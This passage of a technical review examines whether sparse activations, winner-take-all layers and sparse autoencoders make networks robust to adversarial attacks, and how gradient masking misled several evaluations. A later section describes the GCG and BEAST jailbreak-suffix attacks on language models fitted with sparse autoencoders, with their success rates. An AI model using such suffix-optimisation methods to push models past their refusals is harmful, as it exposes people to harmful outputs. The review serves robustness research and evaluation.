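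This theorem is about the gradients of an untrained layer, and it doesn't rule out that inputs beyond the jumps fool the network. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged this. They thought adversarial examples may be unavoidable in an accurate classifier, and asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that attackers had defeated earlier defences of this type by averaging gradients or by using a smooth substitute on the backward pass (BPDA). But they knew of no smooth substitute for k-WTA, and they argued that the errors of any substitute would build up quickly from layer to layer.

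Gradient descent can still train a function this jagged, because training changes the weights and averages the loss over many images. A small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few of those images at a time, so the average loss changes fairly smoothly. Xiao and colleagues had trouble only at low ratios, where training converged slowly. To reach a ratio of 0.1 without adversarial training, they started at 0.2 and lowered the ratio by 0.005 every two passes through the data.

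### The first results

Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). They attacked each network with 40-step PGD, a 20-step variant with momentum, and two attacks that search for the smallest successful change, then reported the network's lowest accuracy across these attacks.

| Activation | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Lowest accuracy under attack |
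|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| k-WTA, ratio 0.2 | Ordinary | 91.7% | about 4% |
| k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | Ordinary | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| ReLU | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| k-WTA, ratio 0.2 | Adversarial | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | Adversarial | 78.9% | 50.7% |

K-WTA also scored higher than ReLU on two other architectures, on datasets of house numbers and handwritten digits, and with two other forms of adversarial training. On the handwritten digits, without adversarial training, a k-WTA network scored 62.2% and a ReLU network scored 0.0%.

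Either sparsity or stronger gradient masking could explain these figures. The networks differ only in their activation function, and the effect grows as the network becomes sparser, as it would if sparsity supported robustness. But the jumps also grow as the ratio falls, so stronger gradient masking would produce the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues gave the larger jumps as the reason a lower ratio should make adversarial examples harder to find. Below a ratio of about 0.1, accuracy fell sharply both with and without an attack.

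Xiao and colleagues did look for a standard symptom of masking, which is that attacks without access to the gradients work better than attacks that use them. They used transfer attacks, in which the attacker creates adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Against the adversarially trained k-WTA network, the most effective source was a second copy trained from a different random start. It left accuracy at 67.2%, compared with 50.7% after the best gradient attack. They regarded this as the strongest kind of black-box attack (one that doesn't look inside the target network) and concluded that the symptom was absent.

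### Plateaus in the loss

In their re-test, Tramèr and colleagues first tried to strengthen the attack by running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but this did not help much. The loss fluctuated wildly from step to step without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

They then plotted the true class's lead over the runner-up as they moved away from an image in a random direction, by at most 0.1% of the pixel range. The lead stayed roughly constant over short distances, with sudden jumps between these plateaus. The gradient on each plateau is valid only for that plateau. Xiao and colleagues had used PGD steps of 0.003, three times the full width of this plot, so a single step could cross many jumps. Taking ten times as many steps doesn't fix this, because the direction of each step is equally uninformative.

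The transfer tests were misleading for a different reason. Networks with the same architecture can learn quite different internal representations if they start from different random weights, so an image that fools one often doesn't fool another. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such a test can't refute a claim of about 50% robust accuracy. Attacks that query the target network directly are much stronger, and Xiao and colleagues had not tried any.

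A staircase is flat on every step and still goes up. To find the overall slope of the loss, Tramèr and colleagues measured it over a wider area:

1. Draw random perturbations δ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the attack limit itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at both x + δ and x − δ, using 20,000 perturbed images in total.
3. Average the results, and move the image in the direction of the average.
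4. Repeat for 100 steps.

This takes two million gradients per image, compared with 40 in the original PGD test. At a ratio of 0.1, accuracy fell to 0% for the k-WTA network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The paper is somewhat unclear about the second step. Its formula averages gradients, but the surrounding text describes a black-box attack that estimates the slope from differences in the loss between points. In principle, the black-box method suits k-WTA better, because a difference in loss includes the jumps between two points, while gradients taken on the plateaus leave them out. Either way, the attack produced images that stayed within the limit and that the real network misclassified.

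Tramèr and colleagues left two attacks that need less computation as exercises for the reader. One requires finding the smooth substitute that Xiao and colleagues doubted could exist. The other creates adversarial examples on a less sparse version of the network, which has smaller jumps, and transfers them to the sparser one.

### Why adversarial training made no difference

An adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests, while an adversarially trained k-WTA network kept only 0.16% when re-tested. The attacks differed, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Adding k-WTA cancelled nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

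Adversarial training can't compute the highest loss that an attacker could cause, so it uses the loss that PGD finds. This is a good approximation for a ReLU network. Xiao and colleagues trained their k-WTA networks with eight steps of PGD, but on a loss landscape full of plateaus, those steps find images that raise the loss little more than random perturbations do. If PGD reaches a loss of 0.5 where the true maximum is 8, the network already handles the image well, so training makes only a small correction. The network therefore learns to resist the weak attacks that PGD finds. Training may even favour weights that make the landscape more jagged, because making PGD fail lowers the training loss just as real robustness does.

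Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several of the thirteen defences they examined. Inventors often said that combining their method with adversarial training was stronger than either alone, but the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone. The remedy is to train against an attack that works on the defended network. For k-WTA, the only attack known to work this well takes about 250,000 times as many gradients per image as the eight-step PGD that Xiao and colleagues used in training. It is not known whether a version with fewer gradients would be strong enough for training, so a k-WTA network trained against an effective attack might still have some robustness.

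### What AutoAttack found

An attack designed for k-WTA reduced accuracy to almost zero, while AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, reduced it less. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on about 50 networks, including an adversarially trained k-WTA network tested with perturbations of up to 0.031.

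| Attack on the k-WTA network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB (smallest successful change) | 79.28% |
| Improved PGD, standard loss | 39.99% |
| Improved PGD, alternative loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack (no gradients), 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four together | 18.50% |

FAB, which relies on gradients, did not fool the network on any image. Square Attack was by far the most effective, and the three gradient attacks together lowered accuracy by only another two points. Gradient attacks are usually more effective than Square Attack on a network without gradient masking. For example, on the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018, the improved PGD attack with the alternative loss lowered accuracy to 44.28%, while Square Attack lowered it to 53.10%.

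*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had listed this reversal as a warning sign of masked gradients. Xiao and colleagues had looked for it with transfer attacks and missed it. The list also includes random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't, and attacks of unlimited size that fail to reduce accuracy to zero.

Even the 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack was too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. They list the network's originally claimed accuracy as 52.4%, which Xiao and colleagues reported for a DenseNet-121, so this may not be the ResNet-18 that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. With that reservation, AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks correctly showed that most of the claimed robustness was false, but a reader who saw only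 its score might conclude that k-WTA gives modest protection.

Conventional adversarial training held up much better. Another group's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a reported accuracy of 46.06%, compared with 43.21% under AutoAttack.

### What a broken defence rules out

The re-tests show that the gains reported for k-WTA were false, but not that sparse networks can't be robust. Tramèr and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions of that kind. They write that some versions of the techniques they attacked may well improve robustness, but that any such claim needs support from strong adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues note that a single successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its inventor has to show that no attack can succeed.

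The certificates for sparse coding show that sparse activations can be robust, at least when units switch on gradually. The failure of k-WTA is therefore evidence against hard switching as a defence, but provides little evidence about sparsity in which small input changes cause small output changes.

The re-tests also don't show whether k-WTA without adversarial training is more or less robust than ReLU. Both score 0% at 8/255, and a comparison at a smaller limit might favour either one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that k-WTA could be less robust, because its fluctuations might create errors where a smooth network would have been confidently right, but they didn't test this.

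### Stochastic activation pruning

K-WTA always picks the same winners for the same image, but some other defences choose the active units at random so that an attacker can't know in advance which ones will respond. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) bases its version on game theory, where a player whose opponent knows their strategy often does best to randomise.

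Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly sets activations to zero in a network after ordinary training, without changing its weights. In each layer, it draws units at random with replacement, usually as many times as there are units. The probability of drawing a unit is proportional to the size of its activation. SAP sets the units it never draws to zero and divides each remaining activation by the probability of that unit being drawn at least once, so that the average over many runs equals the original activation.

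If four units have activations 5, 3, 1 and 1 and SAP makes four draws, the first unit has a 5/10 chance of being picked on each draw. It therefore survives with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The second survives about 76% of the time and the other two about 34% each. When one of the small units survives, SAP scales it up from 1 to 2.9.

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, half the usual limit, a multi-step gradient attack reduced the original network's accuracy from 89.8% to 31.0%. With SAP, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. The attacker averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, so this was already an attempt at an adaptive attack.

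Dhillon and colleagues also computed the attack on the original network, ignoring SAP, and then ran the images through the network with SAP. Accuracy fell to 50.8%, compared with 76.7% when the attack took SAP into account. They attributed the difference to gradients through SAP, which are noisy and take a lot of computation. That is correct, but it also means that the 76.7% measured the noise in the attack more than the robustness of the network.

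Their control experiments also suggest that sparsity alone was not enough to produce even this apparent gain. Permanently removing the smallest weights, without randomness, left the network about as easy to attack as before. Adding random noise to the weights or activations, or removing weights at random, didn't help much either. Dhillon and colleagues did not establish why SAP did better than these alternatives.

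### A re-test that was itself wrong

Athalye and colleagues included SAP in a study of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven of the nine depended on masked gradients, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. They reported 0% accuracy for SAP at a limit of 0.031. This result was accepted for two years, but the experiment behind it contained a mistake.

Guneet Dhillon, the lead inventor of SAP, and Nicholas Carlini, one of its attackers, published the correction together in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). They explain that SAP is supposed to average its output over many runs, but Carlini's re-implementation ran the network only once per image. This would have lowered accuracy on unaltered images, so he doubled the number of draws to compensate. As a result, SAP dropped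 far fewer units than it should have, and the 2018 attack defeated a weakened version of the defence.

Against the correct version, the same attack pushed fewer than half of the images into a chosen wrong class, even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then checked for the usual signs of masking and found that adversarial examples made on the original network succeeded against SAP 70% of the time. This led them to a BPDA attack that ran the image forwards through SAP, including its random dropping, but computed the gradient backwards through the original network. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

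The conclusion about SAP therefore still held, but the evidence for it had to be replaced. The successful attack refined one that Dhillon and colleagues had found surprisingly effective in 2018. It works because SAP never changes the weights. The sparse network is a noisy copy of a dense network that was not robust to begin with, so adversarial examples for the dense network also fool the sparse one.

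The episode also shows that a re-test can make a defence look robust if the attack is too weak, or make a weak attack look successful if the copy of the defence is faulty. Dhillon and Carlini discovered the error only because both groups had released their code. They add that BPDA makes attacks less effective in many cases, because its gradients are deliberately incorrect.

### Stochastic local winner-take-all networks

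The highest robustness figures for any winner-take-all network come from a method that combines competition between units with random choice. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, divide each layer into small blocks of two or four units. One unit in each block wins and passes on its value, and the others output zero. With blocks of two, half the units are active, so the network is much less sparse than k-WTA at a ratio of 0.1.

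The network picks each block's winner at random using the softmax function, which makes each unit's chance of winning proportional to e raised to its value. In a block with values 2 and 1, the first unit wins about 73% of the time and the block outputs (2, 0). Otherwise the block outputs (0, 1). Unlike in SAP, the random choice is part of training, so the weights can adapt to it. The full method also drops connections at random, with learned probabilities, and averages its output over five runs.

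On CIFAR-10, a winner-take-all network trained without adversarial training had 86.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 81.4% under 200 steps of PGD with perturbations limited to 0.031. The same architecture with ReLU had 7.0% accuracy under attack. If the 81.4% were accurate, it would exceed the 73.71% achieved by the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

Panousis and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on handwritten digits. The table shows accuracy under 500 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.3 for four networks that encode their answers in different ways. None of these versions used adversarial training or dropped connections.

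| Output layer | ReLU | Highest unit always wins | Random winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.2% | 30.2% | 90.0% |
| Logistic | 9.3% | 38.8% | 85.6% |
| Logistic, ensemble | 38.2% | 30.3% | 60.3% |
| Tanh with a 16-bit code | 42.1% | 46.2% | 86.2% |

The networks in the last two columns are equally sparse, with one active unit per block. Sparsity without randomness improved the score noticeably in two cases and slightly in a third, but worsened it in a fourth. Gains were large and consistent only when the winner was random. Randomness from another source worked almost as well. The softmax network scored 89.0% when the highest unit won but connections were dropped at random.

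Random choices can make a network more robust, but they also make its gradients noisy, and the attacks in this paper did little to account for that noise. The main text doesn't mention averaging gradients over the random draws. Panousis and colleagues plotted the network's outputs during a PGD attack and found that they fluctuated slightly without a clear trend, whereas those of a ReLU network moved steadily toward a wrong answer. They saw this as a good sign, writing that the attacker is "completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information", but that also describes gradient masking. They also reported that images were further from the network's decision boundaries, but they measured this distance with another gradient attack, so the same problem could have inflated the result.

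### Adversarial training and averaged gradients

Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) tested the method more thoroughly in a second paper, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*. They combined random winners with adversarial training in WideResNet-34, a larger image network, at three widths. The widest had 92.26% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 84.3% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A ReLU network with the same architecture and training had 85.41% and 55.78%. Under AutoAttack, the widest winner-take-all network had 82.60% accuracy, almost 17 points above the best competing result in the paper's comparison.

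Panousis and colleagues repeated two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both refinements of PGD, this time using the mean of 20 gradients at every step. The widest network kept 82.55% accuracy under one and 79.00% under the other. They called the decrease negligible and concluded that gradient masking was not responsible for their results.

Twenty gradients are probably too few to support that conclusion. In these networks, every block picks a separate winner at every position in the image, so a single run makes many thousands of random choices. Averaging n gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √n, which is about 4.5 for 20 gradients and 141 for the 20,000 that Tramèr and colleagues used against k-WTA. The number of gradients doesn't settle the question alone, because k-WTA and random sampling cause different problems for an attacker. Croce and Hein also averaged 20 gradients when they ran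 AutoAttack on three randomised networks, and all three scored lower than their inventors had reported, one by about six points and the other two by more than 20. But for SAP, averaging hid a weakness that was found by using a different backward pass.

A similar attack here would run the image forwards with random winners but compute gradients as if each unit had passed on its value multiplied by its probability of winning. That substitute is smooth and contains no randomness. Panousis and colleagues already train their networks with a smooth approximation of the random choice, so an attacker wouldn't have to invent one. Neither paper describes such an attack in its main text.

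The accuracy on unaltered images is another reason for caution. Adversarial training normally lowers it, yet the widest network reached 92.26%, about seven points more than its ReLU counterpart. Random competition might make for a better classifier. The accuracy could also be high because the attack used in training rarely produced difficult images, so the network trained on images almost as easy as the originals.

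No independent group seems to have published a re-test of these networks. *RobustBench* would not include one, because its leaderboard excludes randomised defences. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022), an overview, cites the AutoAttack figures as support for the method, but it only repeats the earlier figures, and its table labels the networks "Ours". The claims are therefore unrefuted, but they rest on attacks run by the inventors, and tests by their own inventors had also supported k-WTA and SAP.

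Even if the figures held up, sparsity would explain little of the robustness. Xiao and colleagues had tested local competition without randomness on CIFAR-10, as an alternative to k-WTA. With ordinary training, those networks were between 0.9% and 4.6% accurate under attack across three architectures. At the sparser of the two settings, they were also seven to ten percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks on unaltered images.

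## Comparisons under noise and standard attacks: layers chosen for interpretable features

k-WTA and stochastic activation pruning were designed as defences. Other researchers build similar competition into a network to make it easier to interpret, and some report that it also becomes more robust. Some of their tests use gradient attacks, some add random noise to the images, and others corrupt the training labels but leave the test images unchanged.

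### Layers that keep only the strongest inputs

A convolutional layer takes in channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs in the image, and produces new maps. Each value in a new map is a sum of contributions from all the incoming channels, so explaining one value in a layer with 256 incoming channels means considering 256 contributions.

Eigen and Sadovnik (2021), in *TopKConv*, limit the number of channels that a convolutional layer uses to construct each new feature map. They combine this with Dynamic-K, an earlier algorithm that makes fully connected layers sparse by choosing their connections dynamically. They argue that more interpretable networks should be more robust because such networks can rely on features that people understand. They report significantly higher accuracy under attack, without adversarial training or any loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

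K-WTA seemed to offer much the same, until an attack designed for it showed that jumps in the network's output had hidden the adversarial examples. Whether a top-k convolution has such jumps depends on how it ranks the channels. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 4, 3 and 2.9, keeps the two largest and outputs their sum, 7. If the third contribution rises past 3, it replaces the second. The two are equal when they swap, so the output has only a kink, like ReLU's, and no jump. PGD still works well on functions with kinks.

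Now suppose the unit ranks contributions by absolute size, and they are 4, 3 and −2.9. When the third falls below −3, the output drops from 7 to 1. The output can jump similarly if the layer ranks channels by strength before applying the weights, as k-WTA does, because two equally strong channels can make different contributions. With such jumps, the reported gain would be good evidence only if it persisted under an attack that used a smooth substitute for the selection step (BPDA) or estimated the slope of the loss over a wider area. The abstract doesn't mention such an attack.

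*Top-GAP* (2024) moves the selection to the end of the network. Many image networks compute a final map of the evidence for each class across the image, and use the map's average as the class's score. Top-GAP averages only the k highest values, which limits how much of the image a prediction can draw on.

The average of the k highest values changes continuously, so this selection step shouldn't mask gradients. It also doesn't make the score harder to change. An attacker who can raise every position in the map by t raises the score by t, whether the score averages the top k positions or all of them. If the attack is instead limited in ℓ2 norm over the map, the sparse average is easier to change, by a factor of about three for a map of 49 positions and k = 5. Any gain in robustness would have to come from a larger starting margin or from changes that training makes in earlier layers.

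### Lateral inhibition

In the brain, a strongly active neuron can suppress its neighbours, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) imitates this with the softmax function, so that the strongest channel at each position in an image suppresses the others. A person can then explain what the network found at that position by looking at the strongest channel.

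Softmax is smooth, so this layer has no jumps, and the paper proves that it amplifies the winning channel's gradient. An attacker who follows gradients may still have trouble using the losing channels. The paper suggests keeping the layer's inputs between −6 and 6, and at those extremes softmax gives the winner about 160,000 times the loser's share. The losing channel then has almost no gradient, even if raising it far enough would change the network's answer. Gradient masking is therefore possible without any hard selection.

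*ConwayNet* (2026) uses saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, to compare a plain convolutional network with one that has lateral inhibition. On images of digits, 13% of the plain network's saliency fell on background at least three pixels from the digit, compared with 1% for the network with inhibition. With noise in that part of the background, the plain network was 86.2% accurate and the network with inhibition was 98.2% accurate.

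The test involved no adversary, and an attacker could change the object as well as the background. In the network with inhibition, saliency per pixel was 4 to 14 times higher on the object than off it in most images. Someone who can change every pixel slightly would therefore do most of the damage by changing the object, and ignoring the background does not protect against that.

In *LCANets* (2022), Teti describes image networks whose first layer computes a sparse code through competition between units, much like the sparse coders for which Sulam and colleagues proved certificates. The tests included attacks with full knowledge of the sparse layer, which Teti describes as the first of their kind. Teti claims state-of-the-art robustness to noise and other corruptions, but for attacks claims only that a sparse first layer can add to the robustness that adversarial training provides.

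### Features with a single meaning

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether monosemantic features are also more robust. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by giving two altered copies of the same image similar features. They compared it with two sparse alternatives:

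- Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) trains the network in the same way but puts a ReLU on its output features. Most features are then zero on any one image, and each responds almost exclusively to images of one class.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that keeps the k strongest features rewrites the output of the already trained baseline.

NCL changes how the network learns, while the SAE leaves the network unchanged and alters only the classifier's input. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, with some of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

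| Wrong training labels | Dense baseline | SAE features | NCL features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A classifier can still learn from labels that are 90% wrong when the errors are spread evenly over 99 other classes, because the right label is about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. It can do well if it learns this pattern without memorising the errors, and the sparse features seem to make the errors harder to memorise. With 90% wrong labels, the gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, at 3.4 points for the SAE and 9.2 for NCL.

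These results count against the common belief that monosemantic features reduce accuracy. With correct labels, the sparse features were within a point of the baseline on ImageNet-100, and NCL was 1.7 points behind on CIFAR-100. But the experiment measures robustness to wrong labels in the training data, which is different from robustness to adversarial examples, where the images the network has to classify are altered.

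Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on images with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, or real-world shifts in the kind of image. Both kinds of sparse features gave higher accuracy than the baseline, and the advantage grew as the noise got stronger. In another experiment, which like the others involved no adversary, they fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labelled images, and keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points.

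### Random noise and worst-case changes

A noise test may reveal little about robustness to attacks, as a linear classifier with weights w shows. If noise adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ to every input value, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about σ‖w‖₂. An attacker who can shift each value by σ can choose the directions so that the changes add up, which moves the score by σ‖w‖₁. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attacker's effect is about 55 times larger if all the weights are of equal size.

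In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, which would nearly obscure a small image whose values run from 0 to 1. This noise would typically move this linear classifier's score by 0.6‖w‖₂, whereas an attack limited to 8/255, which is hard to see, would move it by 1.74‖w‖₂.

A larger margin helps against both noise and attacks. Averaging over more inputs helps against noise but does not necessarily help against an ℓ∞ attacker, as the earlier comparison of dense and sparse linear classifiers showed.

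The same gap appears in real networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and varied its width. Accuracy on images with blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions rose from 50.2% at the narrowest width to 77.2% at the widest, mainly because the networks classified better in general. Accuracy under PGD attacks at 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

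One direct use of accuracy under noise against attackers is in randomized smoothing, where features that withstand noise could support larger certificates. These certificates would cover only the vote over noisy copies of an image, not the network's answer to the image itself.

### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested interpretable features against an adversary. They inserted SAEs into language models that other groups had trained, without changing the models' weights. A transformer's residual stream is a vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. At one layer, Saiyed and colleagues replaced this vector with the SAE's reconstruction, so all later layers worked from the sparse approximation.

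The attacks were jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with harmful requests. The attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a request, rather than slightly changing pixel values. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which was run for 500 steps, repeatedly swaps tokens in this suffix, using gradients to find promising replacements. BEAST builds a suffix token by token without gradients, keeping the best candidates at each stage.

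Across six models, GCG had a median success rate of 55.0% without an SAE and 19.05% with one. For BEAST, the median was 19.35% without an SAE and 9.7% with one. Both attacks optimised the suffix on the model under test, and GCG computed gradients through the SAE. This makes the test adaptive in an important sense, but the results for individual models suggest that the attack often worked badly. The table shows the share of about 218 requests that produced a harmful reply.

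| Model (layer with the SAE) | No SAE, GCG | SAE, no suffix | SAE, suffix from the model without it | SAE, GCG through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B (12) | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B (19) | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B (34) | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (19) | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (50) | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
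| Mistral 7B (16) | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

Optimising through the SAE made the attack more effective on the Gemma models, as expected. On Gemma-2 9B, suffixes carried over from the model without an SAE succeeded only 9.2% of the time, so testing with those alone would have badly overstated the protection. On both Llama models, however, GCG through the SAE did worse than both the carried-over suffixes and the bare request. On Mistral it did no better than the bare request. An attack that does worse than the bare request has not found the model's weak points, and transferred attacks that beat direct ones are a standard sign of gradient masking.

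A sensible attacker would use whichever approach worked best on each model. Success rates with an SAE would then range from 16.1% to 41.5% and average about 27%, compared with about 59% for GCG without an SAE. The SAEs still roughly halved the attacks' success rate in this study, but a better attack could shrink the difference further.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking can't be the cause, because gradients pass through the SAE without obstruction. But unobstructed gradients can still mislead an attack, as they did with k-WTA. The paper's formula uses a ReLU, while the published Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, whose output jumps from zero to the input value once the input reaches a threshold. The Llama SAEs in the paper's sparsity tests keep only the k most active features, as k-WTA does.

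Measurements of the attack are also ambiguous. With an SAE in Llama 3.1 8B, gradients at successive steps became more alike (their average cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80), and the attack's average loss was 31% higher, meaning it was less successful. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck that leaves the attacker fewer useful directions. It could also mean that GCG got stuck. When they ran GCG for 1,500 steps on 50 requests, suffixes optimised through the SAE succeeded against the Llama model without an SAE 64% of the time, up from 24%. The original 500 steps were evidently too few to produce the strongest suffixes.

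BEAST avoids the gradient problem, but it was a weak attack here, so lowering its success rate is only weak evidence that a defence works. Averaged over the models without SAEs, the bare requests succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the requests with BEAST suffixes.

### Sparsity, depth and the cost to ordinary performance

Saiyed and colleagues also varied the SAE's sparsity. They inserted SAEs with an average of 11 to 310 active features at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and tested suffixes from the model without an SAE.

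| Active features | Success of carried-over suffixes |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B followed the same trend over a smaller range, from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256. Depth also mattered in Gemma-2 9B, where the carried-over suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% of the time with one at layer 35.

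These suffixes were not adaptive, so the consistent trend is weaker evidence for a causal role of sparsity than it would normally be. A sparser SAE also reconstructs the residual stream less accurately, which changes the model's behaviour more. A suffix tuned to one model may fail on a substantially altered version simply because it was not tuned to that version.

Altering a model heavily could also make it worse at everything, including harmful tasks. To check for side effects, Saiyed and colleagues measured how often each model gave harmful replies to requests without a suffix, but did not measure its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Adding the SAEs lowered the rate of harmful replies from 29.6% to 1.8% in Gemma-2 9B and raised it from 18.8% to 26.1% in Llama 3.1 8B.

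Another set of results suggests that lower attack success rates don't always mean more refusals. On jailbreak prompts from existing collections, one classifier labeled 23.2% of replies harmful without SAEs and 16.0% with them. But a check that counted any reply without a refusal as a successful attack gave success rates of 96.0% without SAEs and 96.9% with them. If the models refused no more often, the drop in harmful replies may partly reflect vaguer or less competent answers. A standard test of general ability would help settle this.

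### The same insertion in a vision model

Stevinson and colleagues inserted SAEs into CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and got a very different result. They wanted to know whether SAEs could be used to study attacks, so they had to check that an SAE wouldn't filter the attack out. They collected photographs that CLIP's image network classified correctly before a successful ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.02 (about 5/255), then passed the activations at one layer through an SAE.

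| Images | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| With random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

At least 89% of the attacked images stayed misclassified, wherever the SAE was placed. Stevinson and colleagues reused images that had fooled the original network without optimising them again, so the attack was not adaptive. An adaptive attack would have done at least as well. The network's accuracy was high under random noise, which is a very different test from an attack.

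The results may differ from those for language models because of how faithful the SAEs were. At the first three layers tested, the reconstruction preserved nearly everything the network needed to classify ordinary images, but also the effect of the attack. It blocked a noticeable share of attacks only at layer 11, where it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. An SAE that protects a model by discarding information would produce this pattern, although four layers of one network are not much evidence. The attacks also differ, since a jailbreak suffix consists of discrete tokens and may depend on details that are easier to disrupt.

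Neither experiment tests what happens when a network is trained to be sparse. Inserting an SAE leaves the original weights in place, so the rest of the network still computes with dense features and has not adapted to the bottleneck. Training with a sparse layer, as in NCL, could spread information across features in a way that an added SAE would not, and this could make the network more or less robust.

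The explanation for a model's answer can also change when the answer doesn't. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to a text can greatly alter an SAE's interpretation of a model while leaving the model's behaviour largely the same.

### Training directly for interpretability

If interpretability itself makes networks robust, training for it by some means other than sparsity should help too. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern et al., 2019) tested this by rewarding a network when its gradients resembled a clear saliency map of each image. The training also penalised large gradients, which can improve robustness on its own because large gradients let small input changes have large effects. It did not make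 the network's weights or activations sparse.

The best target maps came from an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, 40-step PGD at 8/255 gave the following results, with all the networks between 84% and 86% accurate on unaltered images:

- With maps from the adversarially trained network, robust accuracy was 14.25%.
- With the same maps after random shuffling of their pixels, it was 1.87%.
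- With maps from an ordinarily trained network, it was 1.84%.
- With a penalty on large gradients and no maps, it was 2.51%.

Smaller gradients alone therefore can't explain the best result, and the content of the maps also mattered. The maps behind that result came from a network that was already robust, with 25.37% accuracy under the same attack. Maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, even though they were smoothed and filtered in the same way to make them easier to read. The experiment shows that a network can gain some robustness by copying a robust network's gradients, but it gives little reason to expect the same from interpretability alone.

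## Comparisons of dense and sparse attention

Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention. If a token's attention weight is exactly zero, a researcher can leave that token out of an explanation, and an attacker who changes it slightly has no effect through that weight. But a larger change may make the weight nonzero, which an attacker can't tell from the gradient.

### How attention weights become exactly zero

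Each transformer layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key vector of every token it can attend to, then rescales the results to get scores. The head converts these scores into weights that add up to one, usually with softmax, which never makes a weight exactly zero. Its output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

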